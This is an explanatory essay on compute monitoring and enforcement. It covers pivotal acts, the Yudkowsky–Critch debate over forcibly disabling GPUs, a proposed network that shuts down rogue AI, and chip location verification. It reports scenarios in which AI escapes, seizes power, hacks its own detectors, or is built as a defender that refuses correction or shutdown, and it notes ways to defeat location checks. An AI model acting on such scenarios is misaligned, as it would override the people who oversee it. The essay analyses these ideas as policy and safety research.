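# Global compute monitoring and enforcement: when defence against dangerous AI becomes a pivotal act

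## Background: defensive hardening, pivotal acts and why computing power can be policed

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Some researchers want states to track these chips worldwide (compute monitoring) and stop anyone from using them for forbidden purposes (compute enforcement). Enforcement could range from ordinary law and locks built into the chips to seizure, sabotage and military force. The proposals mostly aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to control such a system and that it could plausibly drive humanity extinct. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from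 leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

Suppose a government learns, from satellite pictures and a former employee, that a company abroad is running tens of thousands of AI chips in an unregistered building. The chips form a training cluster, meaning that they are networked so they can train one model together. The government can ask the host state what the building is for, demand an inspection, which the host may refuse, or impose sanctions. It can also disable the cluster with malicious code or a missile and explain itself afterwards. At some point in this range of options, enforcing a rule about hardware becomes one state coercing another, and people who agree that the cluster is dangerous can still disagree about where that point is.

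Two older ideas about how to survive dangerous AI help to locate the spot, because they sit at opposite ends of the range.

### Defensive hardening

Defensive hardening means making the world harder to harm by having many actors each protect what they control. A hospital can patch its own servers, and a city can filter the air in its own schools, without power over anyone else.

The best-known programme of this sort is "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, because he expected such breakdowns to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Against disease he wanted clean indoor air, cheap tests and vaccines that local facilities can make from open instructions. He divided digital defence by how easily reasonable people can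 agree on who the attacker is. "Cyber defence" covers cases where they agree easily, such as theft from a digital wallet, and "info defence" covers cases where they don't, such as a disputed claim on social media. An unregistered computing cluster seems closer to the second kind, because its owner may consider it a business while a neighbouring state considers it a threat.

Buterin preferred this route because he thought too many plans for saving the world give a small group extreme and opaque power and then hope that the group uses it well. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), therefore calls for technology that shifts the balance from attack towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. He illustrates this with an imagined epidemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and people carry pocket air testers. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps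 and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one, and the disease dies out.

The 60% matters because hardening can work despite holdouts, but a ban on superintelligence mostly can't. One successful project is enough to cause what the ban was meant to prevent, so Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover every country. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

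Hardening is also slow. Buterin, the leading advocate of decentralised defence, reports in *d/acc* that the criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that the world could build all these defences if it had half a century, but with perhaps three years until human-level AI and three more until superintelligence, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. His first answer to short timelines was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks in the process of causing a catastrophe, which would give everyone with a server a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would support a means of pausing most of the world's industrial AI hardware for a year or two.

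### Two meanings of "pivotal act"

The idea of a pivotal act, at the other end, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work. His definition appeared on the reference site Arbital in 2015. The current version of Arbital's *Pivotal act* limits the term to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later".

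An act counts as pivotal only if it would still make a large difference in a billion years, so many helpful acts don't qualify. Curing cancer fails the test, and so does making a billion dollars on the stock market, because the same people would still be racing to build the same machines. One example that passes is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do about 190 years of work in a week. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, but they would have a much better chance than fifty people racing against everyone else.

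Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or another card stops the game. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slows the dealing by 1% would be even further from the threshold. Disabling a single cluster would seem to change the odds too little to be pivotal.

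The original definition of "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, such as a hostile AI taking over the universe. That made simple questions like "what is the easiest pivotal act?" hard to answer, because the answer depended on whether destroying the world counted. In November 2021, during an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views, one participant raised the problem and, with Yudkowsky's agreement, edited the entry so that the term covered only good events. In the same discussion, somebody suggested firing a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this would be big but not pivotal, since the factories would be back a generation later and everyone would be in the same position.

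Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and shouldn't. The worry was about where research effort goes. Somebody with a grant for AI safety may write about robotic cars and unemployed truckers because he knows he can finish that paper. If challenged on its relevance, he can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostility makes an arms race harder to avoid. Every step is possible, but the paper is still only one small influence among many, and if that were enough to count, nearly anything would be relevant to the fate of the world.

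*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that most people had picked up the phrase from context and were using it for anything that delays human-level AI by a few years or decades. One commenter granted that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting good outcome. Compute enforcement by itself only provides a delay, so it would need such a plan to meet this condition.

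In everyday use, the term "pivotal act" emphasises who acts. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an introductory explainer, says the term typically means a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that aims to reduce the risk from AI significantly, such as using AI to destroy the computing hardware needed for further development. In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch supports humanity making a large change of course, but objects to plans that try to get the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system.

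An action can fit one of these meanings without fitting the other. A treaty that two hundred states sign and keep for centuries might satisfy Yudkowsky's strict definition, but it would not be unilateral. A lone state that wrecks its rivals' data centres fits the everyday meaning, but it may only delay those rivals, which would not meet the strict definition. A workable definition for judging real proposals combines the two and treats a pivotal act as a single actor's step, usually taken with powerful AI, that is large enough to remove the danger from everyone else's AI. Even under the strict definition, it is unclear whether global monitoring counts. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

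### Why chips are the lever

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Computing power is easier to police because chips have to be physically shipped, while a person can carry an algorithm across a border in their head. Scher and colleagues think that verifying limits on AI training is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading model needs thousands of them.

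AI chip production also depends on a few firms. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. To make the most advanced ones, TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China is building its own supply chain around Huawei, but for now a regulator who wanted to count new chips would have few factories to monitor. Chips that have already left the factory are harder to track.

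Regulators also need a measure of how much computing a model took, and the usual one is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. The speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform each second. Nvidia's H100, which serves as a common yardstick, manages about 990 trillion, and an "H100-equivalent" is any amount of hardware with that capacity. No cluster reaches its full theoretical speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Utilisation is the fraction they do reach. The time a run takes then follows:

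training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, that gives

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Anyone who wants to hide such a run can use fewer chips, but the run will take longer. With 10,000 H100s it takes nearly ten months. With 1,000 it takes eight years, by which point the model would hardly be worth having. Monitoring has a chance of working because a big run has to be either conspicuous or slow.

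Policing computing power gets harder, though, as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which by the formula 1,000 H100s could perform in under four months. Buterin made a related complaint in *d/acc* about SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have regulated models costing more than $100 million to train. He noted that DeepSeek's V3 soon matched the best models for about $6 million, and that with newer models the expense was shifting from training to use. A fixed limit on training compute will therefore let through increasingly capable models each year unless somebody keeps lowering it.

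For that reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. They judged in November 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but warned that new methods or a looser chip supply chain could make it inadequate. Buterin is more doubtful about slowing technology in general. He grants in *d/acc* that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but thinks such strategies cannot work forever, because whoever cheats most plausibly gets ahead.

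### How much the job demands of an AI

If people use AI for protection, the choice between hardening and enforcement also changes what sort of AI they have to build. A system that can do nothing of consequence is easy to make safe, and Arbital gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The central question about limited AI, according to Arbital, is which pivotal act would let developers build a system that is much safer because it does that one thing and not certain others.

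An AI that patches software has a narrow job. It reads code and proposes a change, a test shows whether the program still runs, and the program's owner accepts or rejects the change. It still carries some risk, since skill at finding flaws is also skill at exploiting them. An AI that decides whose computers to disable needs far broader abilities. It has to find hidden machines, distinguish a forbidden training run from a weather forecast, predict how the owners will respond, and keep going if they resist. Its errors could start a war, a much worse outcome than the server crash that a bad patch may cause. It also has to weigh harm to bystanders. Arbital's candidate pivotal acts include a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally with "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage", and somebody has to specify what "acceptable" means in a way the AI can apply.

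People can do much of this work without powerful AI. Inspectors can count chips, and governments can order a data centre to close. Compute enforcement of this kind avoids most of the alignment problem, but it raises the political problem of who gets to give the orders.

### Six questions

The same six questions can be put to any scheme for controlling compute, from a voluntary register to an air strike.

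1. Who agreed to it? The hospital that patches its servers needs nobody's consent, since it touches only its own machines. A state that signs a treaty consents to whatever inspections the treaty contains. The host of the unregistered cluster may have signed nothing.
2. Who decides that somebody has broken a rule? A missing entry in a register is a plain fact. What the chips were computing is usually an inference, and the state that draws it may be a rival that would like the cluster gone anyway.
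3. Who acts? An international body may reach the finding and a national air force may drop the bombs, in which case the air force's government has a veto that the body lacks.
4. Could one actor do it alone? This is the feature that troubles Critch. It can also creep in unnoticed, when a system that many states run together depends on one company's signing key or one country's satellites.
5. Does it reach those who refused? Hardening doesn't, and mostly needn't. A halt to superintelligence that binds only the willing leaves the field to everyone else, so any serious version has to say what happens to a non-party, a state that has not joined.
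6. Can it be undone? A government can lift sanctions in an afternoon, and a locked chip can run again once somebody releases it, but a burnt-out data centre takes years to replace. Reversibility protects against mistakes, and it has a price: whatever one government can switch off, its successor can too, which is hard to square with a difference that lasts a billion years.

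## Burning every GPU or building a shared shutdown network: the dispute between Yudkowsky and Critch

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andrew Critch argued, mostly in long forum posts, about who should stop dangerous AI and how. Both thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause human extinction, and that one safe project would not protect the world for long if careless projects carried on elsewhere. By AGI they meant AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. They disagreed about whether a single developer should plan to shut the others down by force. Other researchers then asked whether anybody needs to shut anything down, since a well-defended world might survive some dangerous AI, which would remove much of the case for policing computing power.

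### Why Yudkowsky thinks only a powerful act would work

Yudkowsky made his case in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, are everywhere, and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the big developers all hold back, weaker ones will gain that ability later with a smaller share of the world's computing power. In his view, restraint therefore only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software is halted worldwide.

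His figure of two years was a guess, but a more recent estimate is similar. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States and China both stopped and left everyone else alone, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

If a cautious developer builds only something harmless, a careless competitor (Yudkowsky's stock example is Facebook's AI laboratory) could still destroy the world six months later. Whoever gets AGI first therefore has to use it for a pivotal act that stops everybody else.

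He then argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI could do this and also be safe simply because it is weak. People can't stop every competing project with the means they already have, because the competitors don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. The developer would therefore need an AI that can do things its own makers couldn't work out how to do. An AI like that could also kill everyone, so it is safe only if its makers have succeeded in building it not to. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core that will melt down unless its designers have built in the right properties and somebody maintains them. Practice won't help much, because other people would notice before the AI had failed a thousand times to disable the world's computers.

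Much of this argument depends on the competitors staying opposed. Governments that agreed with one another could use their existing customs officers, courts and armies to close a great many data centres without any AI. Yudkowsky's first step allows for this, because he grants that a worldwide halt would remove the deadline. In 2022 he didn't think the world could simply decide to halt. Three years later Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to bring about a halt. So the argument is strong against the hope that a small, harmless AI will save the world, but much weaker against a large political agreement backed by ordinary force.

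### What "burn all GPUs" stands for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficiently powerful act is "burn all GPUs", which he calls a mild overestimate of the power needed to keep anyone else from destroying the world over the next six months or three years. He doesn't recommend it. The AI would have to send out nanomachines (robots too small to see) to hunt for chips across the open surface of the Earth, and he thinks making such a system safe would be needlessly hard. He expected every act that would work to lie outside the Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable proposals, so he chose one he could honestly disown.

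Yudkowsky also uses the GPU example to test alignment research. When someone proposes a method for keeping an AI under control, he asks whether the method would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He says many clever proposals fail immediately, because the controlled system is either too weak to do this or strong enough but no longer easy to control.

Burning every GPU once would not be enough, because owners would replace them, just as they would rebuild bombed chip factories. To be pivotal, the system would have to keep destroying new GPUs for years while much of the world tried to stop it. Either governments would have to come to accept this, or the system would have to withstand them. Somebody would also have to be able to turn it off once people knew how to build AI safely, or humanity would lose most of the benefits AI could have brought. While the system ran,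 whoever could turn it off would have a kind of power over every government.

A 2025 forum post criticised the GPU example on similar grounds, saying it focuses on hardware and leaves out people and power. The writer argued that people who lost their chips without learning why would rise up, so the AI would have to suppress them for as long as the danger lasted. An AI that could suppress humanity would have little need to burn GPUs, because it would have many other ways to stop people from building a rival. The writer preferred an AI that would demonstrate its abilities harmlessly, explain the danger, switch itself off and leave humanity to choose regulation. That alternative is hard to rely on because it assumes that somebody has already built a superintelligence that will dependably switch itself off, which is a large part of the alignment problem, and that every country would then make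 the same choice. But the criticism of the example seems right, because permanently banning a product that millions of people want is a form of government, even if a machine enforces the ban.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued soon after Yudkowsky's list appeared that a laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how effectively they would respond.

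Yudkowsky granted some of this, telling a questioner that machines able to find and melt every GPU could, with little extra work, melt other things or credibly threaten to. He also admitted that he couldn't see how a developer would realistically get into such a position, because he didn't expect any current owner of a big laboratory, or its government, to go along knowingly. The closest scenario he could think of was the head of DeepMind making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner replied that a small state holding such an AI would be a great temptation to large states.

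### The cost of planning to act alone

Critch had published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) in April, about two months before Yudkowsky's list, in response to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They said that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI let other projects continue, one of those projects would probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to attack the others' hardware, for instance with drones carrying small electromagnetic charges. Some of them were joking, but at least a dozen turned out to be serious when he pressed them.

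Critch accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion. His one amendment to the second premise was that the world would be letting the other projects continue, since the first group isn't the only party able to stop them. A company will probably develop abilities that surprise people well before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help to bring in regulation.

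Most of Critch's post concerns the harm that a plan to use force does before anybody uses it. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who are willing to cross state borders to break into other companies' property, or who will at least tolerate colleagues doing so. These recruits will tend to distrust outsiders, which makes it hard to cooperate with other institutions. They will also come to distrust one another as the team grows, because newcomers may not share the plan and might betray it. If the team does get hold of a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can shut them down or prepare a defence.

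Competing laboratories will also learn of the plan to destroy their equipment, because staff change jobs and talk. They will fear for their businesses, and perhaps for their lives if the attack goes wrong. Each will then have a stronger reason to reach AGI first and to take risks to do so. Critch's second post, *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether employees willing to destroy other companies' property might also leave with an AGI on a memory stick and use it against their own company.

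Critch offered no cases to support these predictions about how people behave. They are still plausible, and some of the mechanisms would operate even if the planners were well-meaning and competent. A laboratory with entirely good intentions frightens its rivals as much as one with bad intentions, because the rivals can't check its intentions.

Critch agreed that humanity should develop tools for disabling computers quickly in emergencies, but he thought it was a bad idea for AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them. His examples of an emergency were an AGI that has escaped onto the internet and "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". A state that is building AI on its own territory has presumably not agreed to let others burn out its computers, so Critch's position already includes force against the unwilling, and his objection is about who should control it.

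Readers objected that Critch had compared a dangerous plan with no plan. One wrote that most organisations don't share the worries of people who talk about pivotal acts, and that calling something "the UN's job" does those people little good if they can't make the UN care. Others pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly in order to study them. By 2022 the world had seen what a pandemic does, and the research had no great commercial value, yet governments still hadn't banned it. AI is harder to explain and worth far more money. On this view, Critch had shown that acting alone has serious drawbacks, but not that acting together is any likelier to succeed. One critic thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude likelier to succeed.

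That estimate looks much too generous if the act has to last. It may well be easier for one laboratory to melt the chips than for two hundred governments to agree on anything. But the laboratory would then have made enemies of all those governments, and would have to negotiate with them or hold off their armies while it stopped them from rebuilding. It would need most of what a world government has, including a way to keep order, and an AI that could provide all this safely.

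Yudkowsky and Critch disagreed less about the leading laboratories than their dispute suggests. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from November 2021, Yudkowsky remarked, at Critch's prompting, that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to be the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond those laboratories. A pact among the leaders would not restrain later developers, and someone would still have to deal with them.

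### Critch's "AI immune system"

In June, Critch gave an example of how many actors might together do what Yudkowsky wanted one actor to do. He imagined that the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. A network of non-nuclear devices spread across it can emit electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy strong enough to wreck electronics. When computing infrastructure appears to be running a rogue AI, the nearest devices physically shut it down. He called this the "AI immune system".

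Critch would call the network a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone else, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each contributed a part, with one designing the emitters, another manufacturing them and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. He thought the shared route would be safer because the change would come in pieces, and easier because nobody would alarm others by planning to remake the world alone. He asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the finished network would be good enough, and admitted that the idea needed many more details.

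Yudkowsky asked how secure "way more secure" was, who would run the emitters, and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what would happen to a country that refused to submit its machines, and whether the plan was to kill its leaders with drones to spare its civilians. He called the body in charge a "world global dictatorship", which assumed the point in dispute, since Critch had imagined something spread over many institutions. But his complaint about vagueness was fair. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be open about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody can tell whether a rival proposal is less frightening until its author spells it out.

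A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems tried to work out what the plan's electromagnetic pulse emitters would involve. He believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on conventional explosives, so he suggested replacing "emitter" with "missile" and seeing whether the plan still sounded as gentle. If the network is in the United States and the suspected AI is in China or Russia, would the network fire across the border? And how often would it fire at an innocent target?

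Even a very good detector would make mistakes at this scale. If the network examined 10,000 data centres once a day each, it would carry out 3.65 million examinations a year. With a false alarm rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag three or four data centres every year. Nobody in the discussion knew how to build a detector anywhere near that accurate, and the commenter wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any particular behaviour that a machine could detect. A human intruder, a spy agency and a researcher testing a company's security may all leave similar traces.

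A rogue AI could also hack the network meant to catch it. Engineers can make some systems very hard to hack by refusing all unexpected input, but a detector of rogue AI has to read whatever the suspect sends. The commenter sketched a way to limit the damage. Many separate machines would inspect the traffic, and each could send only short alerts in a fixed format, through a simple device that cannot transmit anything else, to a supervising computer with no connection to the outside world. Each machine would also send a regular signal that it was still running, and a person would review every alert before anything happened. An attacker who took over one of the inspecting machines could then do little except forge an alert, but if the forgery fooled the reviewer, the attacker would have chosen the target of the strike.

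Another participant, who had been pressing him on this, described four possible outcomes. An imprecise detector will shut down everybody's computers if it triggers easily and miss a rogue AI if it rarely triggers. A precise detector that nobody updates must have been right from the start about AI systems that didn't yet exist. If engineers keep updating a precise detector, attackers can get in through any update or through the people who write it. Only the last option seems worth attempting, and it means some organisation will permanently hold the power to change what the whole network targets.

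### Does sharing the work remove the coercion?

For a data centre in a country that has joined, it largely does. The country installed the emitter itself, under its own laws, and its parliament can have it removed, so this is ordinary regulation, though the method is unusually violent. A company that loses its servers to a false alarm has been badly treated, but by its own government, and it can go to court.

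A data centre in a country that refused is in a different position, because its owner gains nothing if one foreign state designs the weapon, a second builds it and a third gives the order. Critch could correctly reply that a decision by many is less likely to be reckless or selfish than a decision by one, but the country still hasn't consented. To reach the "irresponsible nation" for which Critch partly wanted it, the network must be able to fire without the host's permission, which makes it an instrument of coercion with several owners.

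How much the decision improves depends on how the owners share the trigger. Suppose that five states each hold a key and judge independently of one another. Each would turn its key nine times out of ten in a real threat and one time out of ten in a false alarm. The results are as follows.

| Rule for firing | Fires at a real threat | Fires at a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state may fire | 99.999% | 41% |
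| Three of the five must agree | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 59% | 0.001% |

A majority rule does extremely well here, far better than any state would alone, but the invented numbers overstate its benefit. If all five governments look at the same alert from the same detector, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and five keys will protect innocent targets little better than one. Each state's willingness to fire would also depend on who owns the target. A government may not turn its key against an ally's cluster even when the evidence is good, and may turn it too readily against a rival's. Sharing control helps most when each state can find out for itself what the chips were doing.

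Sharing also takes time. A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky argued that a procedure can make a project less likely to cause harm without making harm less likely overall. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator stopped people from using tests that it hadn't approved. This reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the resulting shortage of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a committee that never fires at an innocent data centre may also fail to fire at a dangerous one. The commenter accepted that the best plan might be a process, but objected to ruling out single acts in advance. He expected that something more local and discrete would be necessary in the end, and feared that flaws would be harder to see in a plan with many layers and participants.

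So the pivotal process answers Critch's worry about frightened laboratories, since no developer would be preparing to attack the others. But it does almost nothing to answer Yudkowsky's question about the countries that refuse.

### Whether hardening would be enough without policing chips

The dispute would matter less if the world could withstand a rogue AI. In a comment on Critch's first post, a reader asked why a safe project would need to stop the others. It could instead supply vaccines against engineered diseases, help people settle conflicts, and announce that it would shut down any AI that actually tried to harm large numbers of people. Such a policy arguably breaks fewer norms than shutting down AIs that have done nothing yet. The same reader later noted that a project that spends time and money on safety may grow more slowly than careless ones. It would then lose its lead and, with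 it, the ability to defend anyone.

Christiano gave a fuller version of the hopeful view. He thinks "pivotal act" is a misguided notion because "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall a great deal. Well-behaved AI systems can speed up alignment research and help convince people that the danger is real. By competing in the ordinary economy, they can also use up what he calls "free energy", the neglected opportunities, such as insecure servers and easy profits, that a rogue AI might otherwise seize to grow very fast.

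The dispute reflects a disagreement about how AI will arrive. Yudkowsky imagines a short period in which one or a few developers have overwhelmingly powerful AI and must use it at once. Christiano expects that before anybody has an AI that can build nanomachines, many people will have had slightly less capable ones, which will already have transformed research and defence. If he is right, no single developer will ever be so far ahead that the world's fate depends on what it does next.

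Christiano says that deciding not to build powerful AI is a difficult policy problem of a kind governments have often failed to solve, and that the response to Covid made him less confident that humanity would rise to the occasion. He still thinks that restricting powerful computers through ordinary political influence is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival would suggest. Like Critch, he objects to a laboratory imposing such restrictions by overwhelming force.

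Vitalik Buterin applied similar reasoning to physical defences in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which AI overtakes humanity within a few years. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. A critic who assumes that attackers will have future technology can't fairly assume that defenders will still be held back by the bureaucracy of 2025. The argument holds only if the second-strongest AI is close behind the strongest and on humanity's side, and if building owners allow the installation.

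The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned the hopeful view into a strategy in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI does research that makes AI more capable, which speeds up the next round of research. In the second, people use AI they can already trust to make the next generation safe, which gives them access to more capable help. The aim is for the safety loop to outrun the capability loop or hold it back. As part of this, AI could harden defences by checking software mathematically for flaws, watching for rogue systems, detecting attempts at manipulation and helping to develop quick, cheap tests for new diseases. The improvement could come from a huge number of separate steps by different people and machines, which Carlsmith calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

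Carlsmith's strategy depends on what he calls a sweet spot, a stage at which AI is capable enough to radically improve the world's defences but still unable to overpower humanity. He isn't sure there will be one. AI may become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or progress may be so fast that the stage ends before anyone has made much use of it. People may also fail to get good work out of the systems while it lasts. If the sweet spot is short, somebody has to slow AI development to prolong it, and Carlsmith says restraint remains extremely important even if AI turns out to be very good at alignment research.

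That may be why Carlsmith's list includes vaccines and secure software, but also AI-designed monitoring mechanisms on chips, hacking techniques for shutting down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, a role for AI in the armed forces that enforce the rules. In a footnote he calls this last role one of the scariest uses of AI for safety. Carlsmith therefore offers little support for the claim that hardening makes policing compute unnecessary, though people could cite his phrase about a thousand cuts to defend it.

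The case against relying on defence starts from the fact that a defender has to protect many weak points, while an attacker needs to find only one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. But it suggests that if AI tipped the balance decisively towards defence in the areas that matter, the world could rely less on difficult measures such as a global pause.

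The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was less hopeful. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argued that in many scenarios even powerful, well-meaning AGIs would fail to hold off a bad one. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. In a passage from his introductory series on AGI safety, quoted by the commenter Max Ra, Byrnes added that a rogue AGI can steal, lie and start wars or blackouts, while a good one can't use such methods. The rogue also doesn't need to get people with different aims to agree.

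The last point is the most difficult for the hopeful view because it doesn't depend on who has the better technology. Buterin's second-strongest AI may be able to fit air filters in every building by 2030, but it still has to wait for planning permission, which an AI releasing a virus doesn't need.

Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or social resilience would solve these problems. The options he thought might work are all drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building defences on an enormous scale, or handing the defence to a friendly AGI that is not "corrigible", meaning that it wouldn't let people correct it or switch it off. The first is compute enforcement or something very like it, and the last gives up human control altogether, so anyone persuaded by Byrnes still faces Yudkowsky's question about who would be in charge.

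Scher and colleagues likewise list strengthening defenders early among the alternatives to a halt, and reject it because they think alignment research is too immature and the problem too difficult. On this view, a defence that depends on trustworthy AI can't be ready until someone has solved alignment, the problem that makes the defence necessary. Carlsmith answers that moderately capable AI may be trustworthy enough to help without an alignment breakthrough first. Who is right depends a good deal on whether the sweet spot exists and how long it lasts, and neither side has much evidence about that.

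Hardening seems worth doing on any of these views, since it makes theft and disease less harmful even if it can't stop a superintelligence. But Carlsmith points out that some of the milder proposals for deterring AI projects rely on states being able to sabotage one another's data centres by hacking. If AI makes every server secure, a government that still wants to stop a foreign cluster would have to bomb it or use controls that the owner had accepted before the dispute began.

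## AI chips that report where they are

Location verification only requires a chip to show where it is, so an owner who agrees to it in advance gives up less than under other controls. The United States is close to requiring it, or an inspection that does the same job, for the AI chips it exports. This is a response to smuggling and has little to do with superintelligence. American export controls, the laws that decide which goods may leave the country and who may have them, are meant to keep the most advanced chips out of China, but smugglers take them there anyway. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the smuggling as beyond dispute, although nobody knows its exact scale. Anyone who wanted to police AI computing worldwide would also have to start by finding the chips, and could use much the same tools.

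### Turning a delay into a distance

The leading method times a chip's reply to a message. Before a chip leaves the factory, its maker stores a secret key inside it and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but can't forge it. Later, a trusted computer at a known location (a landmark server) sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied. The number is new each time, so a recording of an old reply won't pass the check.

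The clock supplies the location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be close:

d ≤ c·t/2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second) and t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, then

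d ≤ 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

Internet traffic mostly runs through glass fibre, where light travels at only about 200,000 km per second, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. This lower limit is good evidence but not a guarantee, because microwave radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light. A chip 1,200 km away on such a link could reply in about 8 milliseconds, and a calculation that assumed fibre would wrongly place it within 800 km.

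A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that a chip is within 1,500 km of the server, but whether that is precise enough depends on where the server is. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so light needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip, and a chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 can't be in Shenzhen. The same reply to a server in Hanoi wouldn't rule out Guangzhou, which is only about 800 km away. A regulator can narrow down the location by adding servers, because each reply places the chip inside a circle around that server, and the chip has to be where the circles overlap.

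A smuggler would struggle to make a chip look closer to the server than it is, because extra delay can only make it look further away. A small computer in Singapore could receive the random number and forward it to a chip in Shenzhen, but the forwarding would make the reply arrive too late. An honest owner's chip can also look too far away, because a busy network or slow signing adds delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the distance limit. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which reduces the network delay but not the signing delay. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To achieve that, a single server would need a reply within about a fifth of a millisecond, so it would have to be in roughly the same city as the chip.

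### What a correct reply leaves out

A correct reply proves that something holding the chip's secret key was within a certain distance at a certain moment. If a smuggler can extract the key and copy it to another machine at the approved address, that machine will keep replying while the chip is used elsewhere. The method therefore depends on how well the key is physically protected.

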